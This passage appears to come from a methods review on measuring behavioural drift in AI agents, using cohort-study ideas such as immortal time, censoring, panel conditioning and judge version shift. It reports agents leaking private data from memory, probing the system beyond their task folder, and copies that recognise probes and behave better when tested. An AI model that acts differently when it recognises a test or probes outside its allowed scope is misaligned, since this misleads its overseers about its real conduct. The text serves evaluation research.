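Suppose that there are only three tasks, A, B and C, and that curiosity falls from 40% to 30% to 20%. In one account the agents change, and any task would show the same fall. In the other, task A tempts 40% of agents, B tempts 30% and C tempts 20%, whenever they meet them. An experimenter can separate the two accounts by giving three groups of agents the tasks in different orders, which researchers call counterbalancing:

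| Order of tasks | If the agents change | If the tasks differ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40, 30, 20 | 40, 30, 20 |
| B, C, A | 40, 30, 20 | 30, 20, 40 |
| C, A, B | 40, 30, 20 | 20, 40, 30 |
| Average by position | 40, 30, 20 | 30, 30, 30 |

In this simple plan, B usually comes straight after A, so anything an agent learns in A still affects its behaviour in B. With 18 tasks, an experimenter can construct 18 orders in which every task occupies every position once and directly follows every other task once. About eleven of the 200 agents could have followed each order. If some tasks only make sense after others, the experimenter can instead start extra agents at task 13 with an empty notebook and compare their work from there on with that of agents that began at task 1.

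The fixed order does not bias the odds ratio of 1.96, because that analysis compares agents doing the same task, and these agents are also the same age.

### The same probes for a growing memory

In real work, the tasks can also change as an agent ages, which makes the effects of age and task hard to separate. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email agent work through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, dated January 2000 to August 2001. The company was heading for collapse and the emails were becoming more sensitive. The running total of unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information, rose for the agent with memory and for one without. Because a running total cannot fall, its rise is little evidence that either agent got worse.

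They therefore saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave each saved copy the same 40 probes, without letting it store anything. A twin without memory answered the same probes. They counted an unsafe reply as a memory-induced violation if the twin's reply was safe and the unsafe content matched a stored record.

In tests on synthetic correspondence from a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate of such violations rose as the memory grew in most of the eight memory designs. Designs that searched widely through old records reached rates of 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent records stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the stored interactions at random did not remove the upward trend, although the rate fell substantially for one design that arranges its notes in a tree. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that the memory's contents matter more than the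 order in which they arrived.

The trend in these rates is more certain than their size. The 40 probes came from a pool that had already produced violations in a pilot run, although a random set showed the same trend at lower rates. The judge, a language model, was also too strict. In an audit of 855 pairs of replies, it labelled 161 violations as memory-induced, and a human reviewer agreed with only 81. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise every point on the curve equally and so cannot create a trend, but they break the errors down by data set and type, not by memory size. In one of their examples, the judge wrongly flagged a reply for mentioning a patient whose name appeared only in the retrieved records. Such errors may become more common as memory grows, because there may be more names for the judge to confuse.

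The human reviewer's labels do support an effect of memory. The reviewer found 83 of the 855 replies unsafe without memory and 177 with it, a difference of 11 percentage points.

In another experiment, the researchers filled the memories of programming agents with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, though with 20 probes a single reply changes the rate by 5 percentage points. The researchers wrote the notes themselves, so the experiment cannot show which agents would have built up a dangerous memory on their own. A cohort study can answer that kind of question.

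### Does curiosity lead to probing?

Opening an unneeded file might lead an agent to probe, for instance because the file mentions an interesting folder elsewhere on the machine. Or something else might cause both. If a task's instructions confuse an agent, it may open every file in its folder and then search the rest of the system for what it thinks is missing.

In this invented example, curiosity has no effect on probing. Agents are confused in 250 of 1,000 tasks. They are curious in 60% of those tasks and probe in 36%. In the other 750 tasks, they are curious in 10% and probe in 12%.

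| | Curious | Curious and probed | Not curious | Not curious but probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused (250 tasks) | 150 | 54 | 100 | 36 |
| Not confused (750 tasks) | 75 | 9 | 675 | 81 |
| All tasks | 225 | 63 (28%) | 775 | 117 (15%) |

Agents are curious in 22.5% of these tasks and probe in 18%, almost exactly the same rates as in the real cohort, and the odds ratio is 2.2. Adjusting for the task accounts for confusion that affects all agents alike, and adjusting for the model accounts for a model's general tendency to get confused, but neither accounts for confusion specific to one agent in one task.

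An agent's own past is another possible shared cause of curiosity and probing. An agent that searched the system in task 3 may have written in its notebook that looking around is useful, and so may open extra files and probe again in task 4. Jiang and Colditz followed agents within each task only until the first probe, so a probe cannot have caused the curiosity that preceded it in that task. But they list adjustments only for the model, the task and the command number, not for probing in earlier tasks. Analyzing only each agent's first probe would help, though it would leave only 72 events.

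Researchers can test the causal claim without telling any agent to be curious, by randomly varying how many extra files the folder contains or how inviting the file names are. If agents with more tempting files probe more often, curiosity is a likely cause. The experiment would also test the obvious remedy of limiting the files an agent can open. This could backfire if agents that find nothing extra in their own folder start looking elsewhere.

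### The model as a genome

Jiang and Colditz compare the underlying model to a person's genes, because it is fixed when the agent enters the study and many agents can share it. The analysis has to adjust for the model. Otherwise, someone comparing agents on a careless model with agents on a careful one might mistake a difference between the models for an effect of the agents' habits.

In other ways a model is unlike a genome. The weights already contain the skills and behavior that training produced, so they resemble genes and upbringing combined. A provider can also replace a hosted model while an agent is still in use. And almost every nurse had her own genome, whereas the 200 agents shared nine models, so each agent had the same model as about 21 others.

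Even when two of these sibling agents on the same model did the same task in the reliability cohort, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If the model and the task made no difference, an overall error rate of 30% would produce such disagreement in about 42% of pairs. So somewhat more than half of the variation in correctness comes from the combination of model and task. The rest may come from the agents' different histories, as the comparison with people suggests, or from random choices in the current task. To tell these apart, researchers would have to restore an agent to its state before a task and let it try the task several times.

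The study covers only nine models, which also limits how far its results apply. For a claim about models in general, they count as nine replicates at most, because some come from the same developer. Jiang and Colditz did not plan to compare the association between curiosity and probing across models, and two or three models could account for most of it. If curiosity went with more probing in at least eight of the nine, that would be fair evidence of a general pattern, because eight or more would agree in direction by chance only about 4% of the time.

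### Immortal time

Recording a habit as it arises also protects a cohort study from a mistake that is easy to make later, when all the logs are available. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a Canadian study of 22,620 patients who had been in hospital with chronic lung disease. The analysts counted patients as users of inhaled steroids if they filled a prescription within 90 days of going home. Users seemed to have a 29% lower risk of death. But patients who died in the first week had little time to fill a prescription and usually counted as non-users. Users had to survive until they filled theirs, so epidemiologists call the time before the prescription immortal time.

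In a cohort study of agents, being stopped is the equivalent of death. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each week stops 10% of those still running for leaking data. After four weeks, 656 are left. Half of these, 328 agents, then start writing themselves checklists, which has no effect. By week 10, the company has stopped another 154 agents in each half.

| Method | Agents with the habit | Agents without it |
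|---|---|---|
| Sort agents by whether they ever had the habit | 47% stopped by week 10 | 74% stopped by week 10 |
| Sort the same way, but ignore weeks 1–4 for agents with the habit | 10% stopped per week | 13.6% stopped per week |
| Count every agent as "without" until it adopts the habit | 10% stopped per week | 10% stopped per week |

In the first row, a useless checklist seems to prevent more than a third of the leaks. In the second row, the analyst has removed the immortal weeks, but the group without the habit still includes all 344 early failures, while the comparison leaves out the early weeks of 328 agents that did not fail. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* also warns that excluding immortal time does not fully remove the bias.

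The third row is right, and Jiang and Colditz use the same approach when they update an agent's exposure with every command. If they had instead asked whether an agent was curious at any point in a task, an agent that probed with its second command would usually have counted as incurious. Another remedy, which the 2026 review *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* recommends, is to start eligibility, exposure and follow-up at the same moment, called time zero. In the example, that means following only the 656 agents still at work after week 4, starting when half of them adopt the habit.

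### Agents that leave early

A company that stops its worst agents can hide drift by raising the group's average. Suppose it starts with 50 careful agents that follow a privacy rule in 95% of tests and 50 careless ones that follow it in 75%, so the average is 85%. Over ten weeks every agent gets 5 points worse, and the company stops 40 of the careless ones. The remaining 50 careful and 10 careless agents average 86.7%, so the average has risen slightly even though every agent got worse.

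Jiang and Colditz did not have this problem because every agent finished every task, whether or not it had probed. If they had switched off each agent at its first probe, as the owner of a working system might, they would have seen 72 probing events instead of 641. Most of the habitual probers would probably have been removed within a few tasks, so the steady rate of probing would have looked like a steep decline.

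Cohort studies of people try to keep every participant. The Nurses' Health Study has obtained more than 90% of the possible person-years, and its searches find an estimated 98% of deaths, according to *Surrogates of Long-Term Vitamin D Exposure and Ovarian Cancer Risk*. *Does Asthma Affect the Risk of Developing Breast Cancer?* puts the response rate at more than 83% after 40 years. A company can follow agents more completely, because it can take a misbehaving agent away from customers, save its state and continue to test a copy in a sandbox. The copy no longer meets real customers, so these tests can show whether the existing habit lasts but not how the habit would have developed.

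If a researcher loses track of an agent before it misbehaves, the agent is censored, and she knows only that it had not misbehaved by then. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medicine, can use these incomplete records. For each week, it calculates the share of agents still under observation that did not misbehave, then multiplies the weekly shares together. This is valid if the agents that left were as likely to misbehave later as those that stayed. Random outages meet this condition, but it fails when a manager shuts down agents that seem unreliable.

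Agents can also be stopped for several reasons. Suppose that each week 10% of agents are due to be stopped for leaking data and another 10% because they cost too much. If the analyst treats the expensive agents as censored, the Kaplan-Meier method gives a 65% risk of a stop for leaking within ten weeks. The company stops only 45% for leaking in that time, because it retires many others first. The 65% is the risk at a hypothetical company that never retires agents for their cost. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which handles several ways of ending at once and would give the 45%. The paper adds that evaluations seldom record how each attempt ended, which the estimator requires.

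### Risk that seems to fall with time

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to agents using a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait. If it waited through all 20 steps, it received 2. They ran 84,540 runs on eight models, in 64 combinations of conditions. They treated taking the early reward as the event and censored runs that lasted all 20 steps at the end. Because no run ended early for any other reason, the Kaplan-Meier curve is the share of agents still waiting at each step.

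About one run in six ended early, and 6% ended at the first step. To compare conditions, they modelled the hazard, which is the chance that an agent takes the reward at a given step if it has waited until then:

log-odds of the hazard = (a value for the step) + (effects of the conditions and the model)

Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in by 8.7, and playing an elderly person multiplied them by 5.6. Being able to see what others chose made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini had a low risk throughout, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite tended to give in at once, and Llama-3.1-8B had one period of risk early and another late. Agents mostly explained giving in by desire at first, and later more often by fatigue or by weighing costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing how people talk about self-control, and do not claim that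 the agents grew tired.

A mixture of agents whose individual risks never change would produce a curve similar to the pooled one, with a spike at the first step and a low risk afterwards, so the pooled curve alone doesn't show that agents become steadier as they go on. Suppose that half of a group has a constant 30% chance of giving in at every step and the other half a constant 2% chance. The risk among the remaining agents is 16% at step 1, about 8% at step 5 and about 3% at step 10, because the higher-risk agents tend to leave first.

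Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same problem affects a well-known reading of METR's data, which record whether agents complete tasks that take people from minutes to many hours. In February 2026, Toby Ord concluded from the way success falls with task length that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a curve of the shape METR fits can never rule out a rising hazard, however precisely anyone measures it, because the data mix easy and hard tasks of the same length.

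Repeated runs of the same task help, because they show how much tasks differ. Suppose that agents succeed in half of all one-hour tasks. If every such task is a coin toss, two runs of one task will both succeed 25% of the time. If half the tasks are always solvable and half never, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao turns this into a formula, which assumes that a task's hazard changes in proportion to a power of the time spent on it:

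chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds

Here k is above 1 if the hazard rises during a task, 1 if it stays constant, and below 1 if it falls. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises, a single run of less than two hours carries as much risk as two one-hour runs.

In METR's older data, the estimates for the five strongest models all indicated a rising hazard, with 95% intervals that excluded a constant one. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. On tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clearly rising hazard. No model in either data set gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. Even a rising hazard would not establish drift, because Zhao's reading assumes that a one-hour task is like the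 first hour of a longer task. If long tasks are harder from the start, the same estimates would appear without any change in the agent.

Bogdanov and his co-authors have data that could largely avoid the mixture problem. They ran each model about 165 times in each combination of conditions, always from the same starting state, so a falling risk within one combination could not come from mixing different agents. The fall still might not be drift, because each agent had access to its step number, and an agent at step 19 has much less waiting ahead of it than one at step 2. To separate the effect of the accumulated history from that of the step number, researchers could tell a fresh agent that it was at step 19 and compare its choice with that of an agent that had waited through the previous 18 steps.

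## When measuring changes the agent or the yardstick

In the marshmallow experiment, an agent at step 19 had already faced the same choice 18 times. Answering a question can change how someone answers it next time, so repeated measurement can produce the change it is supposed to record. Researchers who survey the same people for years have studied this problem and a related one, in which people come to interpret the scale differently. Both problems also arise with agents. In addition, agent studies often use a language model as the judge, and that model can change between tests.

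### When asking changes the answer

A person who takes the same memory test every year may improve because she remembers the items or is used to the format. Psychologists call this a practice effect, and it can hide a real decline. Panel conditioning is the broader term for any effect of taking part in a repeated survey on what people later say or do. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which followed Austrian voters, mentions that respondents learn how the questions work but may also answer with less care or express more extreme attitudes.

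Asking people questions can change their behaviour as well as their answers. In American experiments in the 1980s, researchers asked registered voters to predict whether they would vote in an election less than two days away. The question raised turnout in a small study in 1984 and among some voters in a later, larger one. It had no effect in a 1986 Senate election, possibly because turnout was already very high.

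*Effectiveness of SMS messaging for diarrhoea measurement* reports the size of such an effect in a randomised trial. Families reported by text message whether a child had been ill, and the researchers varied how often they asked. Families asked every day reported diarrhoea in 51.2% of two-week periods, compared with 21.9% for families asked once a fortnight. The adjusted difference was 29.9 percentage points (22.8 to 36.9). Asking three questions instead of one made no difference, and paying for answers made little difference.

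Not all of this difference is conditioning, because a family that answers daily is less likely to forget a mild case and has more chances to report one. The trial also can't show which schedule is more accurate. But a researcher who switched from fortnightly to daily questions halfway through a study would have seen reported illness more than double even if the children were no sicker.

The usual check is to compare long-standing panel members with people who have just joined. The Austrian study had no fresh samples, so it compared members who had completed different numbers of waves, up to 23, on signs of careless answering such as failed attention checks. People who stay for 23 waves may have been more conscientious from the start, so this comparison can't separate the effects of conditioning from those of selection.

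### When the respondent's scale moves

In the 1970s the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues evaluated an Air Force course in communication skills meant to make people less dogmatic. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) reports that participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it. In interviews they explained that the course had shown them how dogmatic they had been all along. Howard called this a response shift.

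He then repeated the study with two groups. One rated itself before and after the course and reported no change. The other rated itself only afterwards, once for the present and once for how it now thought it had been before the course. In this group, 71% reported becoming less dogmatic. Howard called the retrospective rating the "then-test". Its advantage is that both ratings come from the same point of view.

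One objection to the then-test is that people who have taken a course may want it to have worked, and so exaggerate how bad they were before. Howard's later studies partly answer this. In one, the researchers also coded participants' spoken replies to recorded situations, and this more objective measure agreed better with the then-test than with the ordinary comparison. In another, students could recall their original ratings almost exactly but gave different ones when asked how they had really been, so forgetting did not explain the difference.

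A control group does not solve the problem. In the study with the recorded situations, ratings of the past shifted only in the trained groups, so subtracting the control does not remove the shift.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three forms of response shift. In recalibration, a person's internal standard changes. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example of a patient who rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10, had a kidney stone, and then rated the same pain 5. In reprioritisation, the parts of a concept change in importance, as when a patient judging their quality of life comes to care more about family than fitness. In reconceptualisation, the concept itself changes meaning.

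Measurement invariance is the condition that rules all of this out. A question is invariant over time if two respondents with the same level of the trait would give the same answers, apart from chance, whenever they answer. In the simplest model, this is

expected answer at time t = aₜ + bₜ × trait

and invariance requires a and b to be the same at every time. The pain patient's a fell from 0 to −2, so an unchanged pain of 7 produced a 5. A real improvement from 7 to 5 with a constant a would have produced the same answer, and nothing in that one rating can tell the two apart.

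An analyst who asks several questions about the same trait can look for one whose answers change differently from the rest. This assumes that most of the questions kept their meaning. If all their meanings changed together, the result would look like a change in the trait. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes another method, which predicts each person's score and treats a pattern over time in the prediction errors as a sign of response shift. Anything else missing from the prediction could also leave such a pattern. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview-based studies, found that all of them inferred a response shift, and that in 10 the researchers themselves mentioned possible alternative explanations.

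### Probes that an agent remembers

Probes can change an agent in much the same way. If an agent with memory fends off a caller in a probe, it may store a note about the incident and be more careful with the next caller. It may also retrieve its earlier answer and repeat it, which makes it look more stable than it is.

Comparing a memory agent with a control does not remove this effect, because the control has no memory and cannot store the probes. In the company's example, the estimated effect of memory was −8 points. Suppose the memory agent's notes about old probes raise its score on new ones by 5 points but do not help with real callers, who use other tricks. The true loss with real callers is then 13 points.

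A probe may also show the agent that somebody is testing it. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied a persistent agent, Ada, that also contributed to the research. An agent in that position can learn what the probes are for from its own working notes.

Tanner's study also shows how a test procedure can create apparent drift. To imitate a long session, he filled Ada's context with repeated copies of one piece of bureaucratic text. At the start, all 50 of Ada's replies to a challenge about its identity began with "I". After 155,000 tokens of filler they began with "This", as did the replies of the underlying model without Ada's character description. Tanner's main measure of drift, based on the distance between answers to different probes, also fell. But with varied filler it did not change up to 150,000 tokens, and he now attributes the fall to the repetition. He has not repeated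 the first-word test with varied filler, so that result is doubtful too.

### Probing a copy and discarding it

Researchers can avoid conditioning in agents in a way that is impossible with people. They can pause the agent between two tasks, save its instructions, memory and files, start a copy from the saved state, give the copy the probe, record the answer and delete the copy. The original then continues without having received the probe. Each probe should get its own copy, so that one question cannot influence the answer to the next. Zheng and colleagues' study of talking clones used a simpler version, in which the regular probes left the clones' conversation history and memory unchanged.

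The copy may write to its memory during the probe. Blocking these writes would change how the agent works, especially in a probe with many steps, and anything the copy stores disappears with it.

Saved states also allow a better test than Howard's then-test, which relied on people to remember how they used to be. A company that saved its agent's state in June can start a copy of the June agent in December and question it directly, including with questions nobody had thought of in June.

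A company can also measure how much direct probing would have changed its agents. It starts 20 clones, probes ten of them directly every week and leaves the others alone. After three months, it tests copies of all 20 with the same new probes. Any difference beyond chance between the two groups is the effect of the weekly probes.

### Where a copy is not enough

Some of an agent's state may lie outside the files the company saves. The customer-service agent may keep notes in a shared folder, use a live order database and depend on a supervisor who answers its questions. A copy that can reach the live database may issue a real refund during a probe, and the original will later see that refund. A copy cut off from all three may lack whatever made the agent drift. If copies follow the privacy rule in 78% of probes when they can read a duplicate of the shared folder and in 90% when they cannot,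 much of the drift comes through the folder.

A company can easily copy folders and replace its own database with a test version, but it can't duplicate an outside supplier's system or the people the agent works with. Regular callers may have learned over months which stories persuade the agent, and a probe with an invented caller would miss this. Probing a copy measures only how the agent itself responds, so the company also needs records from real work to see how the agent and its surroundings have changed together.

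A copy may also detect that it is a copy from clues such as a jump in the clock, an empty inbox, or a caller with no order history. This gets easier as the agent ages, even if the original has never been probed, because an agent with six months of real cases in memory has more real callers to compare the probe with.

Suppose the agent always follows the privacy rule when it recognises a test and follows it 80% of the time otherwise. If copies of the agent recognise 20% of the probes in June and 60% in December, the score rises from 84% to 92% although nothing has changed for real callers. If compliance with real callers has meanwhile fallen to 70%, the December score is still 88%, so the company would report a 4-point improvement when compliance had actually fallen by 10 points. A constant recognition rate would be less harmful because it would raise every score and make the decline look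 smaller, but would not make it look like an improvement.

The company can make recognition harder by building each week's probes from that week's real calls. It can also test how much recognition matters by telling some copies that they are being tested. If these copies behave the same as the rest, recognition is probably not distorting the scores. If they behave much better, the company should trust the trend only as far as it can show that the agent can't tell its probes from real calls.

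When a provider hosts an agent's model, a copy of the agent's state saved in June and restarted in December will run on whatever model version the provider serves in December. The company therefore has to test each copy on the day it makes it and can't put new questions to the June agent later.

Some providers may also keep the agent's memory on their own servers with no way to export it. In that case the company can use a fresh sample each time, as survey researchers do. It could start 24 similar agents on the same day and probe a different four each month for six months. No agent would have been probed before, but the company would be comparing different agents, so it would need more of them to detect the same change.

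### When the judge changes

The judge that scores the agent can also change. Researchers can measure this change by having the judge's old and new versions score the same material.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several judges score the same fixed research proposals, up to 348 of them. Since the proposals never changed, any systematic difference came from the judge. Many developers expect newer judges to be stricter, but the direction varied:

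| Update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | About 0.3 more lenient | Better at separating flawed proposals from sound ones |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.3 stricter on a small constructed test set, 0.1 on ordinary proposals (may be chance) | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient on ordinary proposals | 93% of the scores were the same number |
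| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter on the test set, 0.73 on ordinary proposals | Still separated flawed from sound |

The Mistral case is the most worrying, because the new version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. Someone who sampled its written comments would have noticed nothing wrong. The update also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but that is only 14 points more than the turnover between two passes of the same version. Much of the change was therefore noise already present when each proposal was scored only once.

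Zhang and Yang sort the failures by what a user can do about them. If all scores move by the same amount, the user can recalibrate. If the judge now weighs the criteria differently, so that proposals change rank, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, and the user has to rescore the old material. If the judge no longer distinguishes between proposals, the user should not adopt it. They estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed test set are enough to tell which case applies, although they set the thresholds after seeing most of their data. With GPT-5.5, recalibration only reduced the share of proposals that switched between passing and failing from 33% to 19%.

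A control agent cancels out a uniform shift in the judge's scoring, but not necessarily a change in which replies the judge fails. Suppose that in 100 probes the memory agent reveals private details outright 8 times and hints at them 14 times, while the control agent does each 8 times. A judge that fails both kinds of reply gives the memory agent 78% and the control 84%, as in the company's example. If the judge is then updated to pass hints, both agents score 92%, and the effect of memory seems to have disappeared.

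The remedy is to keep every transcript and to rescore the old ones with the current judge at every wave. Suppose the average scores come out like this:

| Transcripts from | Scored by the June judge | Scored by the December judge |
|---|---|---|
| June | 90 | 84 |
| December | 91 | 85 |

A company that compared the score recorded in June with the one recorded in December would find a fall of 5 points. But within either column the agent improved by 1 point, and the whole fall comes from a judge that became 6 points stricter. If the old judge is no longer available, the right-hand column is enough to estimate the agent's change. Otherwise, the left-hand column serves as a check. If one column showed an improvement and the other did not, the two judges would be rewarding different things, and a person would have to read the transcripts whose scores had changed.

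Rescoring shows that a judge has changed, but the company needs human labels on at least some transcripts to tell which version is right. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) builds a monitor around a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors, which the current judge rescores repeatedly while scoring new work. A decline in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels points to a change in the judge.

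Checking for change after every new score increases the risk of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after each score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method works like betting at fair odds that the judge has changed, with an alarm if the stake ever grows 100-fold. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of this is at most 1%. Li places ten such bets, one for a stricter and one for a more lenient judge on each of five criteria, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

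To imitate an unannounced update, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The monitor detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. When Li instead gave the old judge a stricter prompt, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the answers. Half of the 120 runs also contained a real decline in the product. All 120 used the same 1,498 answers and the same two versions of the judge, so they show that the monitor is reliable for that change, but not that it is reliable for judge updates in general. The monitor also needs enough anchors. With 50 instead of 200, rescored a quarter as often, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

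Li acknowledges that the human labels may become outdated. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working system in which people label about 300 new items each week instead. The judge counts as having drifted if its agreement with the majority of the human raters falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. Fresh labels keep the standard current, but the raters can change too, and scores from before and after the developers retune the judge are on different scales. A company tracking drift over a year would do best to use both a fixed set of labeled items and a fresh one, and to rescore its old transcripts after every retuning.

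### A changed value or a changed reading

A changed answer is ambiguous even when the judge is unchanged and the agent has never seen the probe. Suppose a caller in a probe asks about his wife's order, and the June copy of the agent refuses while the December copy helps. The agent may have come to care less about privacy. Or, after six months of serving families with shared accounts, it may no longer regard a husband as "another customer", and so follow the privacy rule as firmly as before but understand it differently.

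The same question applies to the personality questionnaire in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, which asks respondents to describe themselves. A clone that has just had 30 rounds of conversation may call itself more sociable because it now has those conversations to describe. That cannot be the whole explanation, since clones that reasoned alone changed too. Zheng and colleagues claim only that the clones' "response profile" on a human inventory drifted, not that their personality changed.

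With saved copies from both dates, the company can test the two explanations:

| Test | If the reading changed | If the value changed |
|---|---|---|
| State in the probe that family members count as other customers | Both copies refuse | The December copy still helps more often |
| Ask each copy to sort 20 written cases into private and not private | They sort them differently | They sort them alike |
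| Use a different privacy case, such as a colleague's salary | Both copies behave alike | The December copy is more careless here too |

No single test is conclusive, because a copy may also read the added sentence or the new case differently. An agent that sorts written cases correctly may still act differently when a caller pleads with it. Agreement among all three tests would be fairly strong evidence.

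Both explanations count as drift if the agent treats real callers differently, but they need different fixes. Adding a sentence to the instructions can correct a misreading, but it would do little for an agent that understands the rule and gives it less weight.

A change in how the agent understands a rule can also be hard to separate in principle from a change in what it gives weight to. The agent might read "another customer" narrowly whenever that pleases the caller. The company can test for this with cases where the narrow reading would displease the caller, such as a woman asking the agent to keep her order secret from her husband. If the December copy still applies its new reading and tells the husband, it has probably changed its understanding of the rule. If it treats him as another customer, its reading follows the caller's wishes, and what it gives weight to has changed.
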